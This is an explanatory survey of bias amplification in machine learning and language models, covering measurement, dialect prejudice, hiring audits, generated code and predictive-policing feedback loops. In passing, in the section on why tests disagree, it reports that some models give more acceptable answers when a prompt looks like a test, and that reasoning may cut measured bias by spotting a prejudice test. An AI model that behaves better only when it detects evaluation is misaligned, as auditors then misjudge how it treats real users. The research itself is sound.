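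For hiring, the older directional measure, from 2021, is usually a better choice than DPA because most people would want to know whether men and women are hired at the same rate. Tokas and colleagues describe a company that receives applications from 200 men and 100 women and hires a quarter of each group. DPA counts these records as biased because the numbers of men and women differ, while the 2021 measure counts them as unbiased because the hiring rates are equal.

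### Weak features, model size and ease of recognition

A model can favour one class even when both classes are the same size, which guessing the majority cannot explain. Leino and colleagues found a cause in gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce error. Before training has finished, or when there are few examples, gradient descent tends to give too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. If more of these weak features point towards one class than the other, together they push predictions towards that class.

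In one artificial dataset, the two classes were equally common and each had one strong feature, but 1,000 weak features all pointed to the same class. The trained model over-predicted that class by 24 points. In related experiments, the excess shrank as the researchers added training examples. A test on photographs of celebrities showed that this kind of bias can be reduced without losing accuracy. A network that predicted whether human labellers had called a face "attractive" over-predicted that label by 7.7 points, although the labels were split almost evenly. When the researchers kept only the most influential features in the network's last layer, the excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%.

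These figures measure how much a model over-predicts a class, regardless of who is in it. Over-prediction leads to a difference between groups only if the weak features are more common in one group, as weakly informative words on a résumé might be.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied differences between groups using groups they could control. They used collections of small images of things such as clothes, animals and vehicles, and randomly assigned half the kinds of object to a positive class and half to a negative class. They then inverted some images, like photographic negatives. Inversion stood in for a protected attribute, since it was easy to see and irrelevant to what the object was. They inverted positive images at a rate of $\tfrac12-\epsilon$ and negative ones at $\tfrac12+\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$, inversion carries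 no information about the class, and at $\epsilon=\tfrac12$ it fully determines the class. They repeated most of the experiments with 20 random assignments of objects to classes and measured amplification with the directional measure from group to class.

The models did not amplify a bias of zero. They did not amplify a total bias either, since it had no room to grow, and on one collection they slightly reduced it because they could not always tell which images were inverted. In between, they amplified it consistently. The amount depended on several choices in training:

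- **Capacity.** Amplification was lowest at a middling capacity, whether the researchers varied the number of layers (8 to 110), the width of the layers, or the penalty on large weights. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models lean on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can detect both the object and the inversion and use the latter to become more confident. The penalty that gave the least amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy.
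- **Training-set size.** Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers increased the data from 10% to 100% of the collection. Amplification was highest in between. With very few examples, the models seem not to have learned the bias well enough to amplify it.
- **Overconfidence.** A model is overconfident if, say, fewer than 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Among large models, overconfidence and amplification rose together. Among small ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose, so overconfidence alone is a poor warning sign.

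How easily the models recognise the group compared with the class explains more of the results than any of these factors. Early in training, the models quickly became accurate on images that were inverted or upright like most of their class, and did badly on the rest. Amplification was strongest then, and declined as the models learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers made inversion the class and the objects the groups, the models reduced the bias early in training. The researchers also blended pairs of images, one showing the class and the other the group. Models reduced the bias when the group image was faint and amplified it when the group image dominated.

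This fits the COCO result, where hiding a person made gender harder to judge than the surrounding objects and gave those objects more influence on the gender prediction. In both studies, the model substitutes an easy judgment for a hard one. Hall and colleagues tested only image tasks with two classes and two artificial groups, so the exact shapes of their curves may not carry over to loans or job applications.

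Some recent evidence does come from decisions about people. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained a small language model to mark short answers from a California science test on a scale of 0 to 2, with human marks as the labels. They compared pupils who were still learning English with the rest. If FP is the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score, and FN the share that it wrongly lowers from it, the model changes that group's top-score rate by FP − FN. The gap between the groups therefore grows by

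$$\left(\text{FP}_{\text{others}}-\text{FP}_{\text{learners}}\right)+\left(\text{FN}_{\text{learners}}-\text{FN}_{\text{others}}\right)$$

The gap grew on all five test questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap already in the human marks. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of examples. Typically fewer than 4% of English learners' answers got the top score, so the model learned what a top answer looks like almost entirely from fluent writers. The researchers also used only 1% of the available training answers, to imitate a question with little data, so a model trained on all of them might do better. Adding 20 artificial answers, which combined the content of fluent pupils' top answers with the style of English learners, reduced the amplification on four of the five questions.

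### One model for two groups

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term for something different: a gap between groups in the size of a model's errors. They compare one model trained on everybody with separate models for each group. Let $R_s(f)$ be the expected squared error of model $f$ on group $s$, let $\hat f$ be the shared model, and let $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ be the separate ones. Then

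$$\text{ODD}=\left|\mathbb E R_2(\hat f)-\mathbb E R_1(\hat f)\right|,\qquad \text{EDD}=\left|\mathbb E R_2(\hat f_2)-\mathbb E R_1(\hat f_1)\right|,\qquad \text{ADD}=\frac{\text{ODD}}{\text{EDD}}$$

The letters stand for the observed and expected "difficulty disparity" and its amplification. Suppose separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.12, while a shared model has errors of 0.11 and 0.17. The gap is 0.02 with separate models and 0.06 with the shared one, so ADD is 3. Any value above 1 counts as amplification.

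ADD can exceed 1 even when the groups are the same size, partly because the groups may follow different rules, so that no single set of weights is right for both. One group's features may also vary more than the other's. In the simplest version of the theory, a group's error is the variance of its features multiplied by the squared distance between the model's weights and the right ones for that group. The same mistake in the weights then produces twice as much error for a group with twice the variance, and anything that makes the weights worse widens the gap.

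A model's weights can become much worse when it has about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as training examples. It can then only just fit every example, including the random noise, and doing so can require extreme weights. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, half from each group, with more features than examples, the separate models train on 5,000 examples each and perform worst at about 5,000 parameters, while the shared model performs worst at about 10,000. ADD therefore dips below 1 near 5,000 parameters and peaks above 1 near 10,000.

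Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can lower ADD, as can stopping training early, which has a similar effect in a linear model. In models with more parameters than examples, ADD generally rose above 1 as the researchers weakened the penalty or trained for longer. In models with fewer parameters than examples, the same changes generally brought ADD below 1, so regularising or stopping early would remove a benefit. A very strong penalty brings ADD close to 1 in every case, but mainly because it keeps all the weights near zero, so the shared and separate models learn equally little.

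Training one model on both groups can also help the worse-off group. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. An image network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A network trained on both did about equally well on each colour, because what it learned from the more accurately labelled red digits also helped it classify the green ones.

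The theory covers linear models, including a simplified neural network without non-linear steps, and assumes that features are roughly normally distributed. The digits experiment suggests that some of it holds more widely. But ADD does not measure predicted shares, such as whether women go from 66% to 84% of cooks. This explains why findings on early stopping seem to conflict. In the experiments of Hall and colleagues, the difference in predicted shares was most exaggerated early in training, whereas short training keeps ADD near 1. A developer who stops training early to reduce a gap in errors could therefore exaggerate the difference in who gets selected.

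### When amplification occurs

There is evidence that training can enlarge a difference between groups, but not that it usually does. Training is likely to enlarge the difference when the evidence about individual cases is weak, the group is easy to recognise, and someone turns uncertain scores into firm decisions. It is unlikely to do so when the evidence is enough to decide nearly every case or the group is hard to detect. A well-placed cutoff can remove most of the increase.

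The 5-point figure from 2017 is not a general rate. Tokas and colleagues tested nine image networks on imSitu activities for which neither gender outnumbered the other by more than three to one. In the gender-to-activity direction, the 2021 measure was slightly negative for all nine, between −0.0005 and −0.0017. DPA was negative for five and positive for four, and never larger than 0.0033. These activities were less imbalanced than cooking, and the test excludes errors in predicting gender, which were a large part of the original result for objects.

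Results for language models are more mixed. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the effects of protected attributes in the models it tested with the same effects in real-world data. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects were larger than in reality, and 7% to 44% of those that disadvantaged a group were reversed. No model consistently made the effects smaller. Because the paper compared the models with real-world data rather than their training data, it cannot show how much of the change came from training.

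Whether a model is found to amplify bias can depend on the baseline chosen for comparison. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its amplification was 0.137 when measured against equal use of "he" and "she", and −0.125 when measured against the make-up of the American workforce in 2016.

A system can also be unfair when its amplification is zero. Wang and Russakovsky also examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly every cutoff. Yet the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged as high-risk, differed widely between two racial groups. Amplification is measured against the training labels, so a system that perfectly copied a prejudiced selector would score zero.

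Developers cannot yet predict which of these results they will get. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of how models change during training, notes that practitioners still measure bias after training and then try to reduce it by trial and error. Wang and Russakovsky found that repeated training runs with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in amplification, so measuring one run may not be enough. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without indicating this variation.

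## What text and image generators do with the stereotypes they learn

A language model is trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It can absorb a prejudice without being trained on any hiring or admissions decisions, because the label it learns to predict is the next word in a passage that somebody wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights to make that word more probable given the words before it.

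Suppose that, in an invented collection of text, the words "The engineer said that" lead on to "he" 70 times in 100 and to "she" 30 times. The best predictions are again the shares in the data, so the model learns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. What it then writes also depends on how a program picks words from those probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls this. If the model has learned a probability $p$ for "he", and "she" is the only alternative, the program writes "he" with probability

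$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At a sampling temperature of 1, the model produces the more common option 70% of the time, as in its training text. At 0.5 the share rises to 84%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. The same trained model can therefore copy the imbalance or enlarge it, depending on the temperature.

Developers call a model at this stage a base model. Most then give it alignment training, which adjusts its behaviour to human preferences or stated rules. Typically, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This reduces open prejudice. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models produced completions that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but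 only some of the models with later training did.

People who rate a model's answers can only correct what they notice. A rater will mark down an insult about a racial group but has no reason to object to advice that somebody should apply for work as a cook. The unfairness of that advice appears only when someone compares it with what the model tells an equally qualified person from another group.

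### Prejudice that only a comparison reveals

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared how language models describe speakers of African American English and standard American English. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard translation ("I be so happy" became "I am so happy"), and another 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. They put each text into a prompt about the kind of person who would say it, and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives. No prompt mentioned race. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

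The adjectives came from surveys, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to describe racial groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 tied most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

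African American English also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious occupations. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. These gaps show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, though they do not predict real sentences, because no court decides cases on a tweet. Further tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

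Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of alignment training by comparing GPT-3, which had not learned from human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which had. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect associations it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers point out that common datasets for this training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. That could plausibly explain the result, but the comparison involves only one pair of models, which may differ in more than their alignment training.

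Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split across 21 stereotypes of race, gender, religion and health. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair social groups with qualities. Their version gives the model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two names beside each. With the names Julia and Ben, and words about weddings and offices, the score is

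$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(\text{Julia, wedding})}{N(\text{Julia, all})}+\frac{N(\text{Ben, office})}{N(\text{Ben, all})}-1$$

where $N$ counts the words given to each name. If Julia gets five wedding words and one office word, and Ben gets two wedding words and six office words, the score is $\tfrac56+\tfrac68-1=0.58$. A score of 1 is a complete stereotype, 0 is no bias, and −1 is a complete reversal.

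All eight models had alignment training, and on average they showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 showed bias despite passing ordinary tests. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. But in one answer reproduced in the paper, it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. Some of this may come from the other meanings of "white" and "black". Associations with African names were weaker, and Bai and colleagues found none with Asian or Hispanic names.

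In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each of them one of two roles. GPT-4 tended to give the Black candidate a secretarial job and the white candidate an executive one. When GPT-4 did both tests in a single prompt, each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. The link comes partly from the test design, since the researchers wrote the decisions to mirror the word lists. GPT-4 was also less biased when it gave a yes-or-no judgment on one person at a time, which matters for the résumé tests below.

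### Four claims about language models

In their commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) use this research to argue that the problem is worse than most people think. They claim that bias in language models is covert and alignment training helps to hide it, that the models amplify human bias, that the bias grows with each generation of models, and that it passes to users. They propose a public registry of each model's biases, limits on bias that tighten over time like energy standards for refrigerators, and a tax that rises with the degree of bias. They also suspect that experts on social cognition "were not at the table" when developers designed alignment training. Lehr owns equity in Cangrade, which works on removing bias from machine learning models.

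The claim about covert bias is the best supported, at least for models up to 2024. The commentary also suggests that alignment training may itself spread bias, but its sources do not establish this. Hofmann and colleagues found no significant change in dialect stereotypes in either direction after this training. The gap between overt and covert prejudice widened because overt prejudice decreased.

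The claim about people rests on a hiring experiment in which participants followed the racial preferences of a moderately biased model. The other two claims need a closer look at what researchers compared the models with.

### Amplified compared with what

According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, studies typically find that models exaggerate effects relative to their training data and the people who produced it. They cite, among others, Hofmann and colleagues, who found dialect stereotypes in models more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. But the people had described a named racial group, whereas the models judged speakers of a dialect from tweets. A fair comparison would show people the same tweets. Even that would not show whether the models exaggerated their training data, which the study did not measure. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores they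 gave models with human scores at all, because the human test relies on reaction times.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) tested stereotypes against a firmer standard, because people's ages are on record. American census data show no clear difference between the ages of working men and women, yet women consistently appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Among celebrities whose birth dates are public, the gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. Text showed a similar bias. Across 3,495 occupations and social roles, the more closely GPT-2 Large linked a role with men, the more closely it linked that role with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

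The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the same model scored résumés from 1 to 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, and each year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. That difference adds up to 1.6 points over 40 years, which would matter mainly where scores are close. Young women scored higher than young men, so a test limited to recent graduates would have found a bias against men.

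Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as amplification, which is accurate relative to the census. It may not be amplification relative to online material, since the 1.6-year gap is smaller than either celebrity gap, but celebrities and job applicants are too different for that comparison to be strong evidence.

Research on image generators has the same ambiguity. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that turns written prompts into pictures, amplifies demographic stereotypes. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) explain in *How I Met Your Bias* that the 2023 study compared the pictures only with real-world statistics. Seshadri and colleagues compared the program's pictures with its training data in their work on what they call the bias amplification paradox. They found that much of the apparent amplification of gender stereotypes came from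 a mismatch between the detailed captions in the training data and the short, gender-neutral prompts in the test.

Suppose the training data contain 100 pictures of engineers, 30 of them women. The captions mention gender for 20 of the women and only 5 of the men, because people tend to remark on what they find unusual. That leaves 75 pictures with the plain caption "engineer", and only 10 of those show women. If someone asks for "an engineer", a model that copies its training data perfectly will draw a woman 13% of the time. The model appears to have made the imbalance much worse, since women make up 30% of the whole collection.

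When Seshadri and colleagues allowed for the mismatch, much of the amplification disappeared, but some remained. This is compatible with what Bianchi and colleagues argued, because the pictures give viewers a distorted impression of who does which job whatever the cause. A developer who wants to correct the distortion needs to know the cause, because rewriting captions would help with a mismatch but do little about a fault in training.

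Roos and colleagues found a further source of variation that involves neither data nor training. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. One setting, the guidance scale $w$, controls how strongly the prompt steers each step:

$$\tilde s = s_{\text{prompt}} + w\,(s_{\text{prompt}}-s_{\text{none}})$$

Here $s_{\text{prompt}}$ is the change the model would make to the picture given the prompt, and $s_{\text{none}}$ is the change it would make without one. The researchers expected a high $w$ to produce more typical pictures, such as a male surgeon, and extra random noise during the process to produce more unusual ones. They tested Stable Diffusion and models trained on deliberately biased collections of images. Changing the settings, without retraining the models, could raise or lower the share of stereotyped pictures.

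### Whether newer models are more biased

Marin-Llobet and colleagues claim that bias grows with each generation, again citing both the dialect study and the word test. Both found stronger hidden associations in larger models, but a larger model is not necessarily from a later generation. Bai and colleagues tested all eight of their models within a few months, and found that discriminatory decisions, unlike word associations, had no apparent relation to size.

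Tests of later models give a mixed picture. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test for 15 stereotypes on models from four companies. They ran it with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These are the average scores:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
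|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The Claude figures come from a single model, whose score fell by more than two-thirds when reasoning was switched on. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near negative ones, such as "cause", which people often write before "damage" or "illness". Reasoning did not reduce those associations, so its effect seems specific to stereotypes. It may do so by helping a model recognise a test of prejudice, in which case the benefit could be smaller in ordinary use.

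Résumé tests contradict the claim more directly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a well-known field experiment in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to one applicant at a time. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

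The yes rate of GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names than for Black names. An earlier field experiment found a similar gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of those nine results were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points. Of 12 later models, ten favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku, and two showed no gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on either race or gender.

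Gao and colleagues think that alignment training first overcorrected the prejudice in the training data and later moved closer to neutral. The results fit that explanation but do not test it, and the comparison has only one "before" model. An average can also hide how much a name matters. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 15% of pairs. It favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the other name in about 1,460, so many Black applicants would have been worse off even though the model favoured Black applicants overall.

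Other tests find a similar preference for women. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), *JobFair* found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one of three industries. Rozado found that nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions.

None of this refutes the findings on dialect, because a model could favour Black names and still mark down African American English. Alignment training might well cover names, which are a familiar cue in discussions of discrimination, whereas Hofmann and colleagues tested dialect, which developers had overlooked.

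Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, looked for bias in open-ended requests, which résumé tests cannot test for. Their program writes a realistic question, changes only the asker's sex, race or religion, and keeps rewriting the questions that produce the most unequal answers. A second model rates the inequality, discounting differences that are relevant to the request and answers that openly discuss a stereotype. When a co-founder asked for an email proposing how to divide a company's shares among three founders, Grok-4 proposed 40% for a male asker and an equal 33% for a female one. GPT-5 was the least biased model overall, but every model showed bias in some scenarios. Because the program searches for questions that cause trouble, its results show where bias can occur but not how often users encounter it. The paper notes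 that earlier work found limited bias in average conversations.

### Why tests disagree on direction

*FairFund-Bench* (2026) compares earlier audits of language models and notes that they produced contradictory results even for the same models. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked the model to do. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. A study that tested only hiring would therefore find the opposite bias from one that tested only pay.

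Bias also depends on whether the model sees one applicant or several. Bai and colleagues found more bias when GPT-4 had to divide two roles between two people, whereas Gao and colleagues showed their models one applicant at a time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants changed the results about as much as the applicants' demographics did.

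A model's answer can also depend on which cue signals a person's group. The same paper cites Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed a model's responses in only partly similar ways. Some audits that use names still find the older pattern. In one, models gave less favourable advice about people whose names are associated with women and racial minorities, and the least favourable about Black women. Another found that hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, though the result varied with the prompt.

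The wording of job advertisements has a similar influence. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models whose weights are public and found that they favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and white candidates when it used coded language about cultural fit. A company could therefore reverse the racial bias of its screening by rewriting the advertisement, without changing the model.

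Some models may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. *FairFund-Bench* cites direct evidence that such prompts draw more acceptable answers about gender. Models also seem to react more strongly to prejudice in one direction than in the other. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models about the statements that male managers are more effective than female ones, and that female managers are more effective than male ones. All ten leaned towards women, mainly because they rejected the first statement more firmly than they endorsed the second. Alignment training that concentrates on familiar prejudices could produce this asymmetry, which would help explain why the preference for women is so common.

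An employer therefore learns little from a general finding that a model is biased for or against a group. A useful test repeats the employer's actual task, with the advertisements, answer format and exact model the employer will use.

### Biases that no data supplied

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that cleaner data would not be enough to correct models, because some biases arise without a prejudiced source. One of their examples is *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), in which language models chose between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, that a person or a language model had described. The models picked the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. The comparison with human judges helps check whether the machine-written descriptions were simply better. The models' preference could disadvantage people who write without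 a language model.

The other example is more relevant to discrimination. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models selection tasks involving new social groups, about which no stereotype could exist, and controlled the quality of the candidates. According to the commentary, the models still came to prefer some groups.

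The title points to exploration, meaning how far a decision-maker keeps trying options that have not yet done well. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that workers from two new groups each succeed at a job 70% of the time. A manager tries one worker from each group, and from then on always hires from the group with the better record. The chance that one of the first two workers succeeds and the other fails is

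$$2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$$

In those cases the manager never hires from the second group again, because its record stays at zero and the first group's record can never fall to zero after one success. So at least 42% of such managers permanently exclude one of two equally good groups, and each has accurate records that seem to justify it.

Cleaning the training data cannot prevent this, because the bias forms while the system is in use. An audit that averages over many runs could also miss it, since different runs may be biased against different groups and the average could show no difference even though most runs were unfair to some group. Auditors have to follow individual runs over time to find the problem, and developers have to make the system keep trying groups with poor early records to reduce it.

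### Decision rules in generated code

Programmers now ask language models to write software that makes decisions, and stereotypes can enter the software's rules. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had GPT-4o write short programs to judge credit risk, predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, or predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The prompt listed the facts available about each person. The researchers ran every program on real records, then changed one protected attribute in each record and ran it again. They counted a program as biased if the change altered the decision for more than 10% of people, a cutoff they acknowledge has no firm theoretical basis.

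They generated 100 programs for each task and prompt. The table shows the share that counted as biased under three kinds of prompt:

| Task and attribute | Model chooses which facts to use | Model first lists the facts it needs | Model is told which attribute is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk: sex | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Income: sex | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Income: age | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Income: race | 0% | 4% | 0% |
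| Reoffending: sex | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| Reoffending: race | 7% | 80% | 0% |

Telling the model to use every available fact raised the figure for sex in credit decisions from 21% to 62%. Google's Gemini gave broadly similar results. Asking the model to list the facts it needed raised the figure for race in the reoffending task from 7% to 80%, so the low figures for race under the first prompt are weak evidence that alignment training had dealt with that attribute.

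The test does not show which group gains, and it counts any strong use of a protected attribute as bias, even where the attribute helps to predict the outcome. For example, older workers often earn more, so a program that uses age to predict income may be accurate, but using it to decide who gets a loan would be harder to defend.

The zeros in the last column also don't rule out bias. Chen and colleagues found that a model told which attribute is protected tends to leave it out, which is fairness through unawareness again. The test changes only the protected attribute, so it cannot detect proxies. For example, the income records include a person's relationship to others in the household, with "husband" and "wife" among the possible values, so a program that ignored sex but gave extra points to husbands would pass.

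## How a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next

A system's decisions often affect the data it is later trained on, because they affect what people observe and record. This feedback loop can preserve an old error, increase it or reduce it, even if nobody involved is still prejudiced.

### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen. In Los Angeles, PredPol, the best-known product, gave officers a map at the start of each shift with boxes marking areas of 500 by 500 feet, according to The Washington Post's *Police are using software to predict crime* (2016). Its formula comes from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast crime rate in place $r$ at time $t$ as

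$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the place's background rate and each $t_i$ is the time of an incident recorded there. The value of $\theta$ sets how much an incident raises the forecast, and $\omega$ sets how quickly the effect fades.

Police records include crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover where they patrol. When the forecast for a district is high, police send patrols there. The patrols discover crime, and the new records raise the next forecast. In a segregated city, location is also a proxy for race. PredPol answered accusations of bias by saying that its algorithm used no data on race (The Markup, 2021), but the algorithm did use location.

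Isaac and Lum (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, simulated this feedback loop in Oakland, California. They ran a public version of PredPol's algorithm on the city's 2010 records of drug crime and compared its forecasts for 2011 with a map of likely drug use that they built from census and survey data. The police had recorded 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard as elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the simulated patrols found additional crime there, the algorithm recommended those neighbourhoods even more strongly.

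The map of drug use is an estimate based on where people live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights group where Lum worked, defends this approach because about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The type of crime is a bigger limitation. The police learn of drug crime mostly by looking for it, but the Los Angeles maps forecast property crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims often report, so the loop should be weaker for burglary.

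### A two-district example

Suppose North and South have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 records in North and 40 in South. The police send out 100 patrols a day, and each has a 10% chance of discovering a crime wherever it goes. The table shows North's average share of the records under three policies.

| Policy | At the start | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
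| Divide patrols in proportion to the records | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Send every patrol to the district with more records | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Divide patrols in proportion, but weight each new record | 60% | 53% | 51% |

If the police divide patrols in proportion to the records, 60 patrols find 6 crimes in North and 40 find 4 in South. The new records show the same split as the forecast, so the forecast appears accurate even though it is wrong. If the police send all 100 patrols to North, the records there grow by 10 a day while South's stay at 40.

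The remedy is to weight each discovered incident by the inverse of the chance that a patrol was there to see it. The 6 incidents in North then count as 6/0.6 = 10, and the 4 in South as 4/0.4 = 10. In general, if the police send a share $p$ of $N$ patrols to a district where each has a chance $c$ of finding a crime, the expected weighted count is

$$N\,p\,c\times\frac{1}{p}=N\,c$$

Dividing each discovered incident by the district's chance of being patrolled cancels out the patrol share, leaving only the crime rate. This works only if every district gets some patrols, because a district with none has no discovered incidents to weight. If the chance of a patrol is 1%, a single incident counts as 100, so the forecast becomes erratic.

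### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues analysed the loop as draws from an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for a district, and the balls of that colour stand for the district's records. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and visit that district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

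When the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the urn model eventually sends all patrols to the district with 11%, but this may take a long time. If each new batch of records replaces the old one, the odds in favour of that district grow by a factor of only 1.1 per batch on average. Starting from an even split, that district receives 90% of patrols after about 23 batches.

Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime and estimated that they actually had 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. A proportionate split would give the first area 56.7% of patrols, but their urn model sent every patrol there when the records contained only crimes that officers discovered. When residents' reports carry half the weight, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which removes most of the error. This assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely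 to report crime.

Their correction discards incidents instead of weighting them. If the police go to a district 90% of the time, the program drops 90% of the incidents they discover there. With two districts, this has the same average effect as inverse weighting, and in simulations with PredPol's own algorithm it brought the forecasts close to the true proportions. But it corrects only for where officers go. If officers in North also stop people more readily than officers in South, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime in North.

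### Evidence from real police forces

The simulations show that a runaway loop can happen, but there is much less evidence that one has. According to The Markup, few independent reviews exist because the companies have not released their raw data. The Markup analysed real PredPol forecasts and found that they disproportionately targeted Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. Skewed records could produce such forecasts without any loop. Researchers would have to show that the software's patrol assignments changed later records, and that those records changed later forecasts, to demonstrate a loop.

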